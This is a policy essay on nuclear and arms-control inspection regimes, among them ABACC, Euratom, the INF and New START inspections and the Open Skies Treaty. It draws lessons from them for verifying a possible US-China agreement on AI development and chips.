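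Uranium enrichment is the technology most worth protecting. Brazil enriches uranium in centrifuges that its navy developed, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the rare isotope uranium-235 from the rest. In 2004, as Brazil prepared to start a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, northwest of Rio de Janeiro, it kept the centrifuges behind panels and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them. Brazil said it was protecting its own valuable design. The IAEA wanted to see enough to be sure that nobody could divert material or use the plant in undeclared ways. Late that year they agreed that inspectors could see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but not the centrifuges themselves.

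Inspectors can do much of their work at an enrichment plant without seeing the centrifuges, by measuring what goes in and what comes out. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, of which 0.7%, or 7 kg, is uranium-235. If the plant produces 100 kg of reactor fuel at 4%, the fuel contains 4 kg of uranium-235, and the remaining 900 kg of waste should contain the other 3 kg. If inspectors find only 2 kg in the waste, 1 kg is missing.

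This method has a weakness, which is why the pipes mattered. An operator could feed undeclared uranium through the same machines and remove the product by another route, and the declared figures would still balance. An operator could also reconnect the machines to enrich uranium well beyond what a power reactor needs. Seeing the pipework helps inspectors rule out both. Surprise visits also help, as do the dust samples (56 in 2024) that ABACC takes from the plants it inspects, because single particles can reveal undeclared enrichment.

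Resende is a good example of managed access, but its lesson is fairly narrow. Inspectors did not need to see the centrifuges because uranium obeys conservation of mass. Brazil could also physically cover the centrifuges while leaving everything the inspectors needed in sight.

### A submarine that inspectors can't follow

Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine, the *Álvaro Alberto*, will be harder to safeguard. It will carry conventional weapons and run on low-enriched uranium, but its fuel will spend long periods inside the reactor of a warship whose movements are secret, where no inspector can measure it. Kassenova (2016), in *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards*, notes that nobody has yet safeguarded such a programme in a state without nuclear weapons.

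Article 13 of the four-party agreement allows a country to use nuclear material in submarines under "special procedures", which it has to negotiate. Brazil raised the subject in December 2021 and sent the IAEA a proposal in May 2022. Later that year the IAEA responded with ideas for protecting sensitive information while still showing that no material had gone into weapons. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), a report by its Director General, lists four more meetings between May 2023 and November 2024. It also describes a procedure for checking the design of a land-based prototype reactor without exposing secrets, which inspectors tested at the site in September 2024. The overall arrangement was still unfinished.

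The procedures for Brazil's nuclear submarine still appear to be unfinished. In November 2025 Japan's *Statement by Minister Shimizu Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Shimizu, 2025) acknowledged that the talks had accelerated. In May 2026 Brazil (2026) told the conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it was holding regular consultations to develop the procedures. The work may be less urgent than the diplomacy suggests, since *Why Brazil Is Building Latin America's First Nuclear Submarine* (Williams, 2026) reported new delays to the vessel that July. The four parties' liaison committee met again in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November.

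ABACC has taken part in these talks from the beginning. Half of its secretariat is Argentine, so Brazil has given its old rival a part in discussing how to inspect its most sensitive military project, which reflects well on their relationship. But negotiating inspection of this one submarine programme has taken more than four years, even though the parties trust each other and have three decades of joint practice.

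### Did inspection make the peace, or the other way round?

ABACC has never had to deal with a proven violation, and in its 2024 report it found no evidence that either country had broken the agreement. The inspections may deter cheating, or neither country may have wanted to cheat. Kassenova points out that the two countries' competition never grew into an arms race like India and Pakistan's, which makes the second explanation quite plausible.

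The order of events also suggests that the inspections grew out of political trust. The two countries had settled the dam dispute, cooperated during a war and returned to civilian rule before they agreed to inspections. President Collor had also shut down the Brazilian military's secret nuclear programme. In September 1990 he went to an air base in the Amazon and threw a spadeful of lime into what was meant to be a nuclear test site. Brazil had therefore made the political decision to have no weapons to hide before it let the inspectors in. ABACC traces its creation to a process of building mutual trust.

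Inspection added to the friendship that Brazil and Argentina already had. Dunlap credits ABACC with creating the confidence the two countries needed to establish themselves as states without nuclear weapons. Both brought the treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America into force in 1994 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty later in the decade. Inspection also gave their engineers and officials a routine that has outlasted many changes of president.

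CEBRI's *Brazil-Argentina Critical Minerals Cooperation*, a 2026 article in the journal of a Brazilian foreign-policy institute, attributes this durability to symmetrical verification, continuity among the technical staff, insulation from the foreign ministries and a shared interest in avoiding an arms race. The claim about foreign ministries is doubtful, since Dunlap's list of the commission's members in 2022 includes a foreign-ministry official from each country. The other factors fit the history well. By the late 1980s both countries could enrich uranium, so both had nuclear work to show inspectors and something to lose.

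Brazil and Argentina also had a less discussed motive for inspecting each other, which was their shared objection to a treaty that they thought denied technology to poorer countries. Both faced pressure from suppliers, and Luers, in *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone*, describes how they joined the global system "as one front". Mutual inspection let them answer foreign suspicion without first accepting the treaty, so it was useful to both even if neither had much fear of the other.

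ABACC's mandate is also limited to the material and plants that the two countries declare. Kassenova suggests that they could authorize it to look for undeclared ones too. The IAEA usually does this under an Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives its inspectors wider access. Neither country had signed one when Kassenova was writing, and in May 2026 Brazil still insisted that they are voluntary. If a rival's main fear is a secret project, ABACC offers less reassurance than its inspection figures suggest.

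### What ABACC's own directors think of copying it

ABACC presents itself as a possible inspiration to other regions, and Brazilian diplomats have recommended it as a model for the Middle East. Fernández and her Brazilian counterpart, Orpet Peixoto, were more cautious when Dunlap interviewed them in December 2014. Peixoto thought the world had "a lot to learn from ABACC" and that parts of the system might work even in the Middle East. But he admitted that it would be difficult between countries with less confidence in each other or with a different nuclear weapons status. Fernández doubted that the model would take hold elsewhere. In South America, she said, trust began among engineers and technicians and only later reached the politicians.

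Between them, the directors named three conditions for founding such an agency. The two countries need compatible technical systems, their political and military leaders need to have built confidence in each other, and both countries must be willing to submit to a strict inspectorate, which the directors said is uncommon. According to Dunlap, 114 countries belong to nuclear-weapon-free zones, which have less demanding rules, while ABACC has two members.

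Dunlap himself thinks the model is unlikely to work where only one rival has nuclear weapons, as in Korea. He wonders whether it might suit India and Pakistan, since living side by side as nuclear powers for almost 25 years must have required a good deal of mutual confidence. That seems too generous, because two states can avoid nuclear war out of mutual fear, which doesn't make either more willing to open its plants. ABACC also has to confirm that no material goes into weapons, and in India and Pakistan some of it does. An agency there would have to exclude the military plants, and it would lose the complete coverage that makes ABACC's accounts meaningful.

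Luers argues more modestly that some of ABACC's techniques could be used elsewhere even if the institution can't be copied. Her main example is a method of sampling uranium gas that makes the samples less dangerous to transport. She is surely right, but a sampling method doesn't give a government a reason to admit a rival's inspectors.

### Which of these conditions hold between the United States and China?

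Of the conditions behind the Brazil-Argentina arrangement, rough parity applies best to the United States and China, since each has laboratories that the other would like to see. Americans who think their country is well ahead will say that China would gain more from visits, but Brazil and Argentina were never exactly equal either.

The United States and China also have plenty of engineers who could understand what they were inspecting, but they lack the long acquaintance that Argentine and Brazilian specialists had. Those specialists began meeting every month in the mid-1980s to work out a common accounting system, after a decade of visits. The joint paper by Shih, Song and colleagues shows that some American and Chinese researchers are working together on verification. These researchers might be compared to Cosentino's visitors at Atucha, but they are not yet a group of officials with authority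 to open facilities to inspection.

ABACC's way of recruiting inspectors would also cause problems in AI. Its inspectors know the plants because they work in the same industry. In AI, an engineer from an American laboratory would inspect a Chinese competitor for two weeks a year, then return to work with whatever they had learned. Retired engineers, or government employees barred from joining a developer for some years, would be safer, but their knowledge would soon be out of date.

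The United States and China do not meet the condition about weapons at all. Both use AI in their armed forces and intelligence services, and neither has done anything like what Collor did before the inspectors came. Both would have military work to hide from a joint agency from its first day, so the slow submarine talks may be a better guide to the agency's problems than the routine visits to power plants.

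Washington and Beijing have not reconciled either. The incident channel they agreed to set up in September 2026 is at best comparable to the 1980 cooperation agreement between the military presidents of Brazil and Argentina, which contained no promise to give up a path to nuclear weapons. Brazil and Argentina took another eleven years to create ABACC. Six years before the incident channel, the leading language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, a distant predecessor of today's systems, so if the process is that slow, the AI technology that inspectors are meant to inspect could be obsolete by the time they start.

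There is also no AI equivalent of the IAEA to inspect alongside the two countries and report to excluded states.

ABACC's handling of anomalies depends less on friendship than any other part of the arrangement. Brazil and Argentina gave inspections to a joint agency because they expected inspectors to eventually find something that looked wrong, and they did not want each discrepancy to become a diplomatic crisis. The United States and China would need that protection more than Brazil and Argentina did, but they would find it harder to arrange, because a commission with two members from each side can settle a dispute only if someone is willing to vote against their own government.

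## How does Euratom inspect a nuclear-armed member?

Inspectors from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, work for the European Commission, the European Union's executive. If a government keeps them out, the Commission can go to court, so no one has to vote against their own government. Euratom has inspected civil nuclear plants in France, and in Britain from 1973 until 2020, although both countries have nuclear weapons. No other arrangement has given outside inspectors such wide compulsory access to a nuclear-armed state, but the access doesn't cover weapons work.

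### Inspection as the price of uranium

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Euratom Treaty in March 1957, when Europe was short of energy and the United States was the world's largest supplier of nuclear material. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that the six countries created safeguards mainly so they could import American nuclear material, which the United States wanted to remain traceable and in civilian use. Safeguards were also a way to keep West Germany from building nuclear weapons. The Community became the nominal owner of its members' fissile material, but companies kept possession of it and an unlimited right to use it.

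France accepted Euratom inspection before it had nuclear weapons, since it did not test a bomb until 1960. Britain is a better example of an armed state admitting inspectors, because it had been a nuclear power for two decades when it joined. But it was joining a common market, and membership included Euratom inspection.

### What the inspectors may see

Chapter VII of the treaty (Articles 77 to 85) sets out the inspectors' powers. The Commission must satisfy itself that operators do not divert nuclear material from its declared uses and that they respect any conditions agreed with foreign suppliers. Inspectors therefore check whether an operator's declaration is true, not whether the use is peaceful. For this reason, Mildenstein does not consider Euratom a classical non-proliferation system.

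Operators must describe their plants to the European Commission, keep records of their nuclear material and report directly to the Commission. Their governments have no right to intervene. The detailed rules are in the Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which replaced a 2005 regulation on 6 July 2025. The European Commission (2025) explained that the old rules had gradually become less effective, mostly because technology had advanced. Some of the old reporting forms remain in use until October 2028. The operator of a new plant sends a preliminary description once it has settled the main design, and a complete one at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. After that, it reports every change in its stock each month.

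The regulation asks less of operators whose material is harder to turn into a weapon. It measures enriched uranium in "effective kilograms":

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

A hundred kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 4% counts as 100 × 0.04² = 0.16 effective kilograms. The same weight enriched to 90%, which is suitable for a bomb, counts as 81. A site that holds one effective kilogram or less faces lighter rules.

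Article 81 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives inspectors access "at all times" to all places and data, and to everyone whose job involves nuclear material, as far as their task requires. A government may send officials to accompany the inspectors, but these escorts must not delay the work. The Commission must consult a government before an inspector's first assignment in its country, and that consultation covers all the inspector's later visits. The IAEA, by contrast, needs a state's consent to the inspectors it designates.

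If someone refuses inspectors entry, the Commission applies for an order to the President of the Court of Justice of the European Union, who must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The country's authorities must then get the inspectors in. The IAEA has no court to turn to, and its agreements instead provide for arbitration, which Mildenstein notes nobody has ever used.

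In 2016 Euratom had more than 130 inspectors, who made 1,167 on-site inspections, almost 10% of them unannounced. It made 82 unannounced or short-notice inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021, but the pandemic makes those years unrepresentative. The inspectors are permanent EU officials of many nationalities, and in 2016 almost 60% had more than 15 years' experience. Unlike ABACC's part-time inspectors, they don't return to a competitor's plant after two weeks. But Chapter VII doesn't bar a French official from inspecting a French plant, whereas ABACC always sends its inspectors across the border.

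According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), a new AI tool means Euratom's inspectors have to review 98% fewer events in surveillance footage by hand.

### What happens to a company that breaks the rules

Article 83 provides for four sanctions on companies. The Commission can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under an outside administrator for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. If a government is at fault, the Commission can set it a deadline to comply. If the government misses it, the Commission or any member state concerned can take the case straight to the Court of Justice.

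Mildenstein lists eight sanctions from 1990 to 2006 and describes another from 2021.

| Year | Operator | Country | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | ANF | Germany | Outside administration |
| 1992 | UKAEA Dounreay | Britain | Warning |
| 1994 | Escuela Técnica Superior | Spain | Warning |
| 1994 | ATUE Cadarache | France | Warning |
| 1996 | Jenson Tungsten | Britain | Warning |
| 1997 | Enusa Juzbado | Spain | Warning |
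| 2005 | UKAEA Harwell | Britain | Warning |
| 2006 | BNG Sellafield | Britain | Warning |
| 2021 | Not named | Not named | Warning |

Five of the nine sanctions were against operators in Britain or France, including two against the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a public body. Having nuclear weapons evidently did not protect a country's civil plants from criticism. However, both countries had large nuclear industries in which things could go wrong, and none of their operators received more than a warning.

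The Commission imposed a heavier penalty only once, when it put the German company Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF) under administration in August 1990. ANF challenged the decision, and in 1993 the Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission could act against past breaches as well as continuing ones.

The 2021 case shows more about what Euratom can miss. IAEA inspectors, who have a mandate to look for undeclared material, found nuclear material that was not in an operator's books. The operator had earlier reported it as used up, discarded or sent to waste, but it was still on the site and badly stored. Mildenstein argues that this was probably not a diversion, because the fault lay in unreliable accounting. The IAEA took no enforcement action, and the Commission issued the warning under Euratom's power to punish operators.

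### Where the inspectors have to stop

Article 84 forbids the Commission to discriminate between materials according to their intended use, so in principle safeguards cover all of them. But it exempts material meant for defence once it is being specially processed for that purpose or is in a military establishment under an operational plan. France is now the only member that can use this exemption, since all the others have renounced nuclear weapons.

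The 2025 regulation fully exempts plants, parts of plants and materials that France has assigned to defence. For those that are only "liable to be assigned" to defence, the Commission and France agree how far the rules apply. If a plant handles civil material at some times and potential defence material at others, its operator must still declare the plant's design. The operator of a plant that handles both at once must do so too, with exceptions for national security. In either case, the civil material stays in the accounts that inspectors check. Inspectors may therefore know exactly how much civil plutonium is in a building without knowing anything about the military plutonium there.

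That could let an operator hide a loss of civil plutonium by using military stock. Suppose, with invented figures, that a store's books show 480 kg of civil plutonium but 20 kg is missing. If civil and military stocks look alike, the operator could borrow 20 kg of military plutonium before the inspectors arrive and return it after they leave. The inspectors would count 480 kg and find nothing wrong.

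France has little reason to try this. If it wants more material for weapons, it can usually openly assign some to defence, unless a foreign supplier sold that material on condition of peaceful use. The exception is tolerable largely because Euratom does not limit how many weapons France may have, so inspectors are not trying to catch France doing something it badly wants to do.

The Court of Justice has read the military limit broadly. The first dispute concerned Jason, a small reactor at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich that Britain was dismantling. The Commission wanted data on the disposal of the reactor's radioactive waste. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the Commission argued that protecting the public from radiation was a single task, whether the source was civil or military. Britain replied that the treaty covered only civil uses. Agence Europe (2005) reported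 that a chamber of 13 judges agreed with Britain in April 2005. Nuclear Engineering International noted that the Commission could "possibly" ask again under another power if it had the Council of Ministers' support.

The second dispute was over HMS *Tireless*, a British nuclear-powered submarine that was in Gibraltar for repairs from May 2000 to May 2001. Verdú Baeza (2006), in the *Revista de Derecho Comunitario Europeo*, says its arrival caused a deep social crisis on both sides of the border with Spain. The Commission accused Britain of breaching a Euratom directive by failing to tell the public what to do in a radiological emergency. Advocate General Geelhoed, the Court's adviser, recommended dismissing the case, although Agence Europe's *Advocate General Geelhoed regrets people were not informed about nuclear submarine* (2005) reported that he was sorry the public could not be kept informed.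 The Court dismissed the case in March 2006.

Both cases concerned public health rather than safeguards, and it is hard to see what an enemy would have gained from figures on the waste from a dismantled training reactor. The Court nonetheless held that none of the treaty applies to military uses, a much broader exemption than the one for materials in Article 84.

### Is this just allies inspecting themselves?

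When governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected to letting Euratom stand in for the IAEA, arguing that a group of Western allies would then be inspecting itself. Moscow worried most about West Germany. Vaynman and Volpe found that West German officials, in turn, worried about Soviet spies among international inspectors. Euratom's members wanted to keep their own system. The compromise let states sign safeguards agreements as a group but required the IAEA to make its own measurements and reach its own conclusions.

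The charge of self-inspection has some merit. The Euratom Treaty requires the Community to help nuclear industries grow, so the Commission promotes the industry it polices. When the Commission puts a company under administration, it must agree on the administrator with that company's government.

Mildenstein replies in effect that the inspectors are independent, because the Commission employs them directly and no member state controls them. The sanctions on British and French operators support her, though one might discount her view a little because she works for the Commission. The members also had reasons to watch one another, especially West Germany. The inspectors' independence is a good answer to the fear that one government will protect its own plants. It doesn't rule out collusion among all the members, so outsiders also need the IAEA, as they do with Brazil and Argentina.

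The IAEA inspects Euratom members without nuclear weapons under an agreement in force since 1977. At first it sent as many inspectors as Euratom did, often just to watch Euratom's work, which wasted a lot of effort. In 1992 the two agencies adopted the principle of "one job, one person". They now share equipment, laboratories and training, and Euratom sends the IAEA operators' accounts every month, but each agency still draws its own conclusions. Since 2004 the IAEA has also had wider rights to search for undeclared material. Euratom concentrates on checking what operators declare and does not routinely take environmental samples.

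In France, Euratom covers all civil material, while the IAEA visits only certain civil installations. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Inspections* says the Commission's Euratom inspections there far outnumber the IAEA's. Governments outside the European Union therefore rely mostly on Euratom's findings about French civil plants, and on France's own statements about the rest.

### What Britain kept after it left

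Britain left Euratom and the European Union in January 2020, and the old arrangements expired at the end of that year. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a British agency, took over safeguards on 31 December, according to its *Safeguards Annual Report 2022*. It applies British regulations made in 2019 to holders of civil nuclear material. The IAEA still visits, but ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* records only 31 inspections at four designated facilities on two sites.

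A national regulator and a limited outside check have thus replaced a foreign inspectorate that could enter all of Britain's civil plants. The inspectors left because the treaty that had brought them in no longer applied, not because Britain objected to them. Any inspection that a state accepts as part of a larger bargain carries this risk.

### Could a similar bargain work for AI?

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement is similar to the Euratom bargain, since states would accept safeguards to buy advanced chips. This could work on countries that have to import them, and China wants better chips than it can make. It is much harder to apply to the United States, whose companies design the best ones. American firms do rely on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, but Taiwan and the Netherlands both look to the United States for their defence, so neither is well placed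 to demand inspections there.

France and Britain also gave up less than a leading AI state would, because they opened their civil plants to inspectors but kept making weapons. An agreement that limits the training of advanced models would restrict what the United States and China are competing over. Each would therefore have a motive to use any exemption to get around the limit, whereas France has no comparable motive.

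A defence exception would also be much harder to draw for AI. A kilogram of plutonium can't be in a civil store and a warhead at the same time. Euratom can even apply conditions to part of a mixture. If an operator blends 30 kg of uranium that carries a supplier's condition with 70 kg that doesn't, the condition applies to 30% of what comes out. Dividing an AI model this way makes no sense, because the same model weights can be used both to answer a company's customers and to help plan an air strike. The armed forces can also run a copy without taking anything away from civil users.

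If the agreement exempted every model with a military user, a government could remove any model from inspection by giving its army an account. If it exempted data centres that are "liable to be assigned" to defence, nearly all the important ones would be exempt. The Jason ruling suggests that judges may accept a broad reading of such words, even when inspectors want something fairly harmless.

Even exempting only a fixed share of a country's chips from inspection could leave it enough for a forbidden training run. Suppose the run needs 2.4 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day, and the country has 100,000 chips. If it reserves 20,000 for defence, inspectors can watch 80% of its computing power, but the exempt chips could still complete the run in 120 days. With only 2,000 exempt chips, the run would take 1,200 days, more than three years, by which time it might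 no longer matter. Negotiators would therefore have to base the size of the exemption on how long a secret run would take, and reduce it as chips and algorithms improve.

A better idea in Article 84 is to start the exemption late. Plutonium leaves Euratom's system only when someone begins processing it for defence. An AI agreement could similarly keep all large training runs under inspection, whoever the customer is, and exempt only what the armed forces do with the finished model, such as adapting it with secret data or connecting it to weapons. Inspectors would check the size of the run and never see the military version. Large-scale adaptation would need its own limit, because otherwise a government could do most of the training after the inspectors had left. Defence ministries would also have to let foreign inspectors into the data centres where their future systems begin, which Euratom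 has never asked of France.

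## What did Washington and Moscow let others see, on the ground and from the air?

The United States and the Soviet Union let foreigners much closer to their nuclear weapons than France has. For thirteen years, each kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. Between 2011 and 2020, Americans and Russians counted the warheads on each other's missiles. From 2002, both countries let more than thirty other countries photograph their territory from the air. The inspections have since ended, and both countries have left the agreement that allowed the flights.

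### Thirty inspectors at a factory gate

The INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. The Soviet Union wanted to keep making a permitted missile, the SS-25, at a factory that had assembled SS-20s in Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals. Both missiles left the factory by rail in large canisters of similar size and weight. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the main differences were that the SS-25 had a third stage and that its second stage was 3.07 metres long, against 2.87 metres for the SS-20. American inspectors had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister without learning much else about a missile that the Soviet Union was entitled to keep secret.

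The two governments solved this by keeping the inspectors outside the factory. Up to 30 inspectors could live next to it, watch the exits day and night and patrol the perimeter. They measured any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. If a railcar held a missile, they could pull the car through CargoScan, an imaging machine that showed the missile's length and diameter inside its canister. Eight times a year they could pick a canister, have the end opened and look inside. The factory's managers did not know which canister the inspectors would choose, so they could not safely hide an SS-20 in any of them.

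The United States made no missile that resembled a banned one, but it still accepted Soviet inspectors at a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules Corporation had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. The inspectors probably learned little of importance there, but their presence made the arrangement equal. The plant was still operating, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the site each week. The American agency in charge had a double fence two miles long built around it, and the staff took security training. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that the agency's head promised the local press that American escorts would ensure that the visitors "do what they have to, but no more". Magna is a useful precedent for AI because a private company, and not only a government, had to accept inspectors from a rival state at its gate.

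Washington also hired a private company to do much of the inspecting. A subsidiary of Hughes Aircraft, a defence contractor, supplied up to 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk under a $1.8 million contract. So employees of the American arms industry were watching a Soviet arms factory, much as ABACC's inspectors come from the neighbour's nuclear industry. Their industry ties mattered less at Votkinsk, because the inspectors never saw the production line.

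The worst dispute came in March 1990. Soviet officials had raised questions about the safety of CargoScan's X-rays, the storage of its tapes and its operating procedures, and they did not yet accept that it was ready for use. On 1 March they brought out a railcar carrying a missile and refused to let the Americans scan it. The railcar sat in a building in the American compound for eight days while the two governments argued. Then the Soviets removed it and sent out two more without a scan, although they opened the first canister when the American commander asked. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

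The two governments settled the dispute within weeks because both still wanted the treaty, but it was damaging politically. A former inspector recalled in The Moscow Times (2015) that Senator Jesse Helms and other American opponents of the treaty were already using delays to CargoScan as proof that nobody could verify peace.

Inspections under the treaty stopped in 2001, as the two sides had agreed from the start. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned cruise missile. The inspectors might not have helped settle that accusation even if they had stayed, since they could see only what came out of one factory.

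Andersson Sundén and colleagues begin their proposals for AI inspection with the example of the Votkinsk missile factory. The comparison works best for chips, because inspectors at the gate of a data centre could count the racks of chips going in and out and compare the totals with a declaration. It works less well for trained models, which can leave a data centre through a cable, whereas a missile has to leave its factory by road or rail.

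### Ten missiles a year

New START, in force from February 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted the warheads actually on each missile, whereas START I had assigned a set number to each launcher. Satellites cannot count the warheads on a missile, so inspectors had to do it on site.

Each side gave the other a list of how many warheads each missile carried. It could then make 18 inspections a year:

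| | Type One | Type Two |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum per year | 10 | 8 |
| Where | Bases with deployed weapons | Sites with only non-deployed weapons |
| Main task | Check the base's declared data and count the warheads on one chosen missile | Check the declared data |

The hosts could cover the warheads, so inspectors could count them but not see what they looked like. START I had allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that each Type One visit covered what had taken two visits under START I. Both sides used their full quota in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, and by early 2020 they had made 328 inspections between them.

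Ten missiles a year may sound too few, but a short calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose that a state secretly puts extra warheads on a fraction *f* of its missiles and that the inspectors choose at random. The chance that ten checks find at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *f*)¹⁰

If one missile in ten carries extra warheads, ten checks have about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation. In the earlier invented example, a 20% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating, and ten checks reach that when only about 2% of the missiles carry extra warheads. The calculation covers only declared missiles and assumes that the host cannot remove the extra warheads before the inspectors arrive, which is why the notice was short.

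Random checks work well for missiles because a large violation involves many of them, and inspectors could expose it by finding any one. A state might break a limit on AI training with only one forbidden run at one site, so the same number of random visits would be much less likely to find it.

The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. By the time travel was easy again, Russia had invaded Ukraine. In August 2022 Moscow barred American inspectors, saying that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty. He complained that the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect them, a blunt expression of the fear that inspectors will help an enemy choose its targets. The United States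 called the suspension legally invalid.

Russia said it would still respect the limits, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that the two countries were not holding talks on the subject.

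On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and they set no timetable for the dialogue (Reuters, 2026). China has little reason to accept limits while it has just over 600 warheads and the other two have more than 5,000 each (Associated Press, 2026).

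China never joined the INF Treaty, New START or the Open Skies Treaty, so the United States is the only one of the two leading AI states with decades of experience with a rival's inspectors. That experience is becoming dated, because US teams have not inspected a Russian missile for more than six years.

### How an observation flight works

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft fly overhead and take photographs, to show that neither was preparing a surprise attack. The Soviet Union refused. It regarded the flights as espionage and thought the Americans had more to gain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). The second objection was reasonable, since the Soviet Union was the more closed society and there were no satellites yet.

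When President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, both countries had been photographing each other from orbit for years, so overflights could reveal much less that was new. At the suggestion of Canada's prime minister, Brian Mulroney, Bush proposed including all the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. They signed the treaty in Helsinki in March 1992, and it came into force in 2002. It doesn't limit weapons, but it requires members to allow one another's observation flights.

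The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) gives each member a passive quota, the number of flights it has to accept each year, and an active quota, the number it may make. A state's total active quota can't exceed its total passive quota, and any two states have equal rights to fly over each other. Russia and Belarus, which counted as one territory, had to accept up to 42 flights a year. To stop one state from using up another's quota, the treaty also sets a limit for each pair of states:

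maximum flights by A over B = half of A's active quota or half of B's passive quota, whichever is less

Spain, for example, has to accept four flights a year, so no single country can make more than two of them.

The observing state gives at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival, which leaves the host time to stop a sensitive exercise or cover equipment. The observing state chooses the route, and the host can ask for changes because of weather or flight safety but can't put any area off limits. The only area always closed to flights is a strip ten kilometres wide along the border with any country outside the treaty. The visit has to end within 96 hours.

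The treaty also limits what the aircraft can carry:

| Sensor | Sharpest detail allowed |
|---|---|
| Still and video cameras | 30 cm |
| Infrared scanner, which records heat | 50 cm |
| Radar, which works through cloud | 3 m |

A limit of 30 cm means that the camera can't separate two objects less than 30 cm apart. Inspectors can tell a tank from a truck in the images, but they can't examine the electronics on either. Since the same camera captures finer detail from lower down, the treaty sets a minimum height for each one. All the equipment has to be on sale to every member, and the aircraft can't carry anything that records radio signals. On the way to and from the observation area, the sensors are blocked by covers that can only be removed from outside the aircraft.

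The host's officials fly on board as monitors. The host can also insist on supplying the aircraft, in which case the observers fly as passengers who may check the work. To prevent the host from cheating by fitting poor cameras, the treaty requires it to provide sensors of the full permitted quality, unless both sides agree otherwise.

AI inspectors could use a similar procedure. A host that distrusts foreign equipment could supply the measuring device, provided the inspectors can test it and the agreement sets both a minimum and a maximum standard.

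### A view for states without satellites

Most of the treaty's members have no observation satellites, and most have no suitable aircraft. Members without an aircraft can borrow or rent one, or share a flight. Belgium, Canada, France, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain shared a single pod of cameras that they moved from one country's aircraft to another's. The observers and the host both receive the photographs, and any other member can buy a copy, according to *Open Skies*, an account by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), where the members meet.

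Under the Open Skies Treaty, a small country could choose a route over Russia or the United States, put its own people on the aircraft and take pictures that the host could hardly dismiss, because the host's officials had been on board and had signed the mission report. The INF Treaty and New START gave non-nuclear states no comparable rights. Open Skies would also have made it harder for Washington and Moscow to collude, since neither could stop the other members from looking.

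Members of the Open Skies Treaty had made about 1,500 flights by October 2019, almost a third of them over Russia and Belarus. In 2014 Ukraine invited extra flights to watch its border with Russia. These gave other governments pictures that did not come from American intelligence, though they did not stop the war. After the American withdrawal from the treaty, Lavikainen (2020) warned in *Turbulence in arms control* that European countries would lose an important source of intelligence if Russia also left.

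Open Skies still fell short of inspection by outsiders, because the small states were members on equal terms and had to open their own skies in return. They also saw only what was visible from the air, so they could not learn warhead numbers from the flights.

### Was the United States right to leave?

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and left that November. Its main complaint was that Russia had broken the rules, and it had some good examples. Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, which made the area hard to cover. It also kept aircraft ten kilometres away from its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as the treaty allowed for borders with non-members. Russia calls the two regions independent countries, but most of the world considers them part of Georgia, which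 is a member. There had also been disputes over flights near Moscow, some of which the members had resolved. Russia, in turn, accused the United States of breaking the rules.

These were real violations, but leaving was an odd remedy, because it ended American flights over all of Russia when Russia had restricted them over only small parts of the country.

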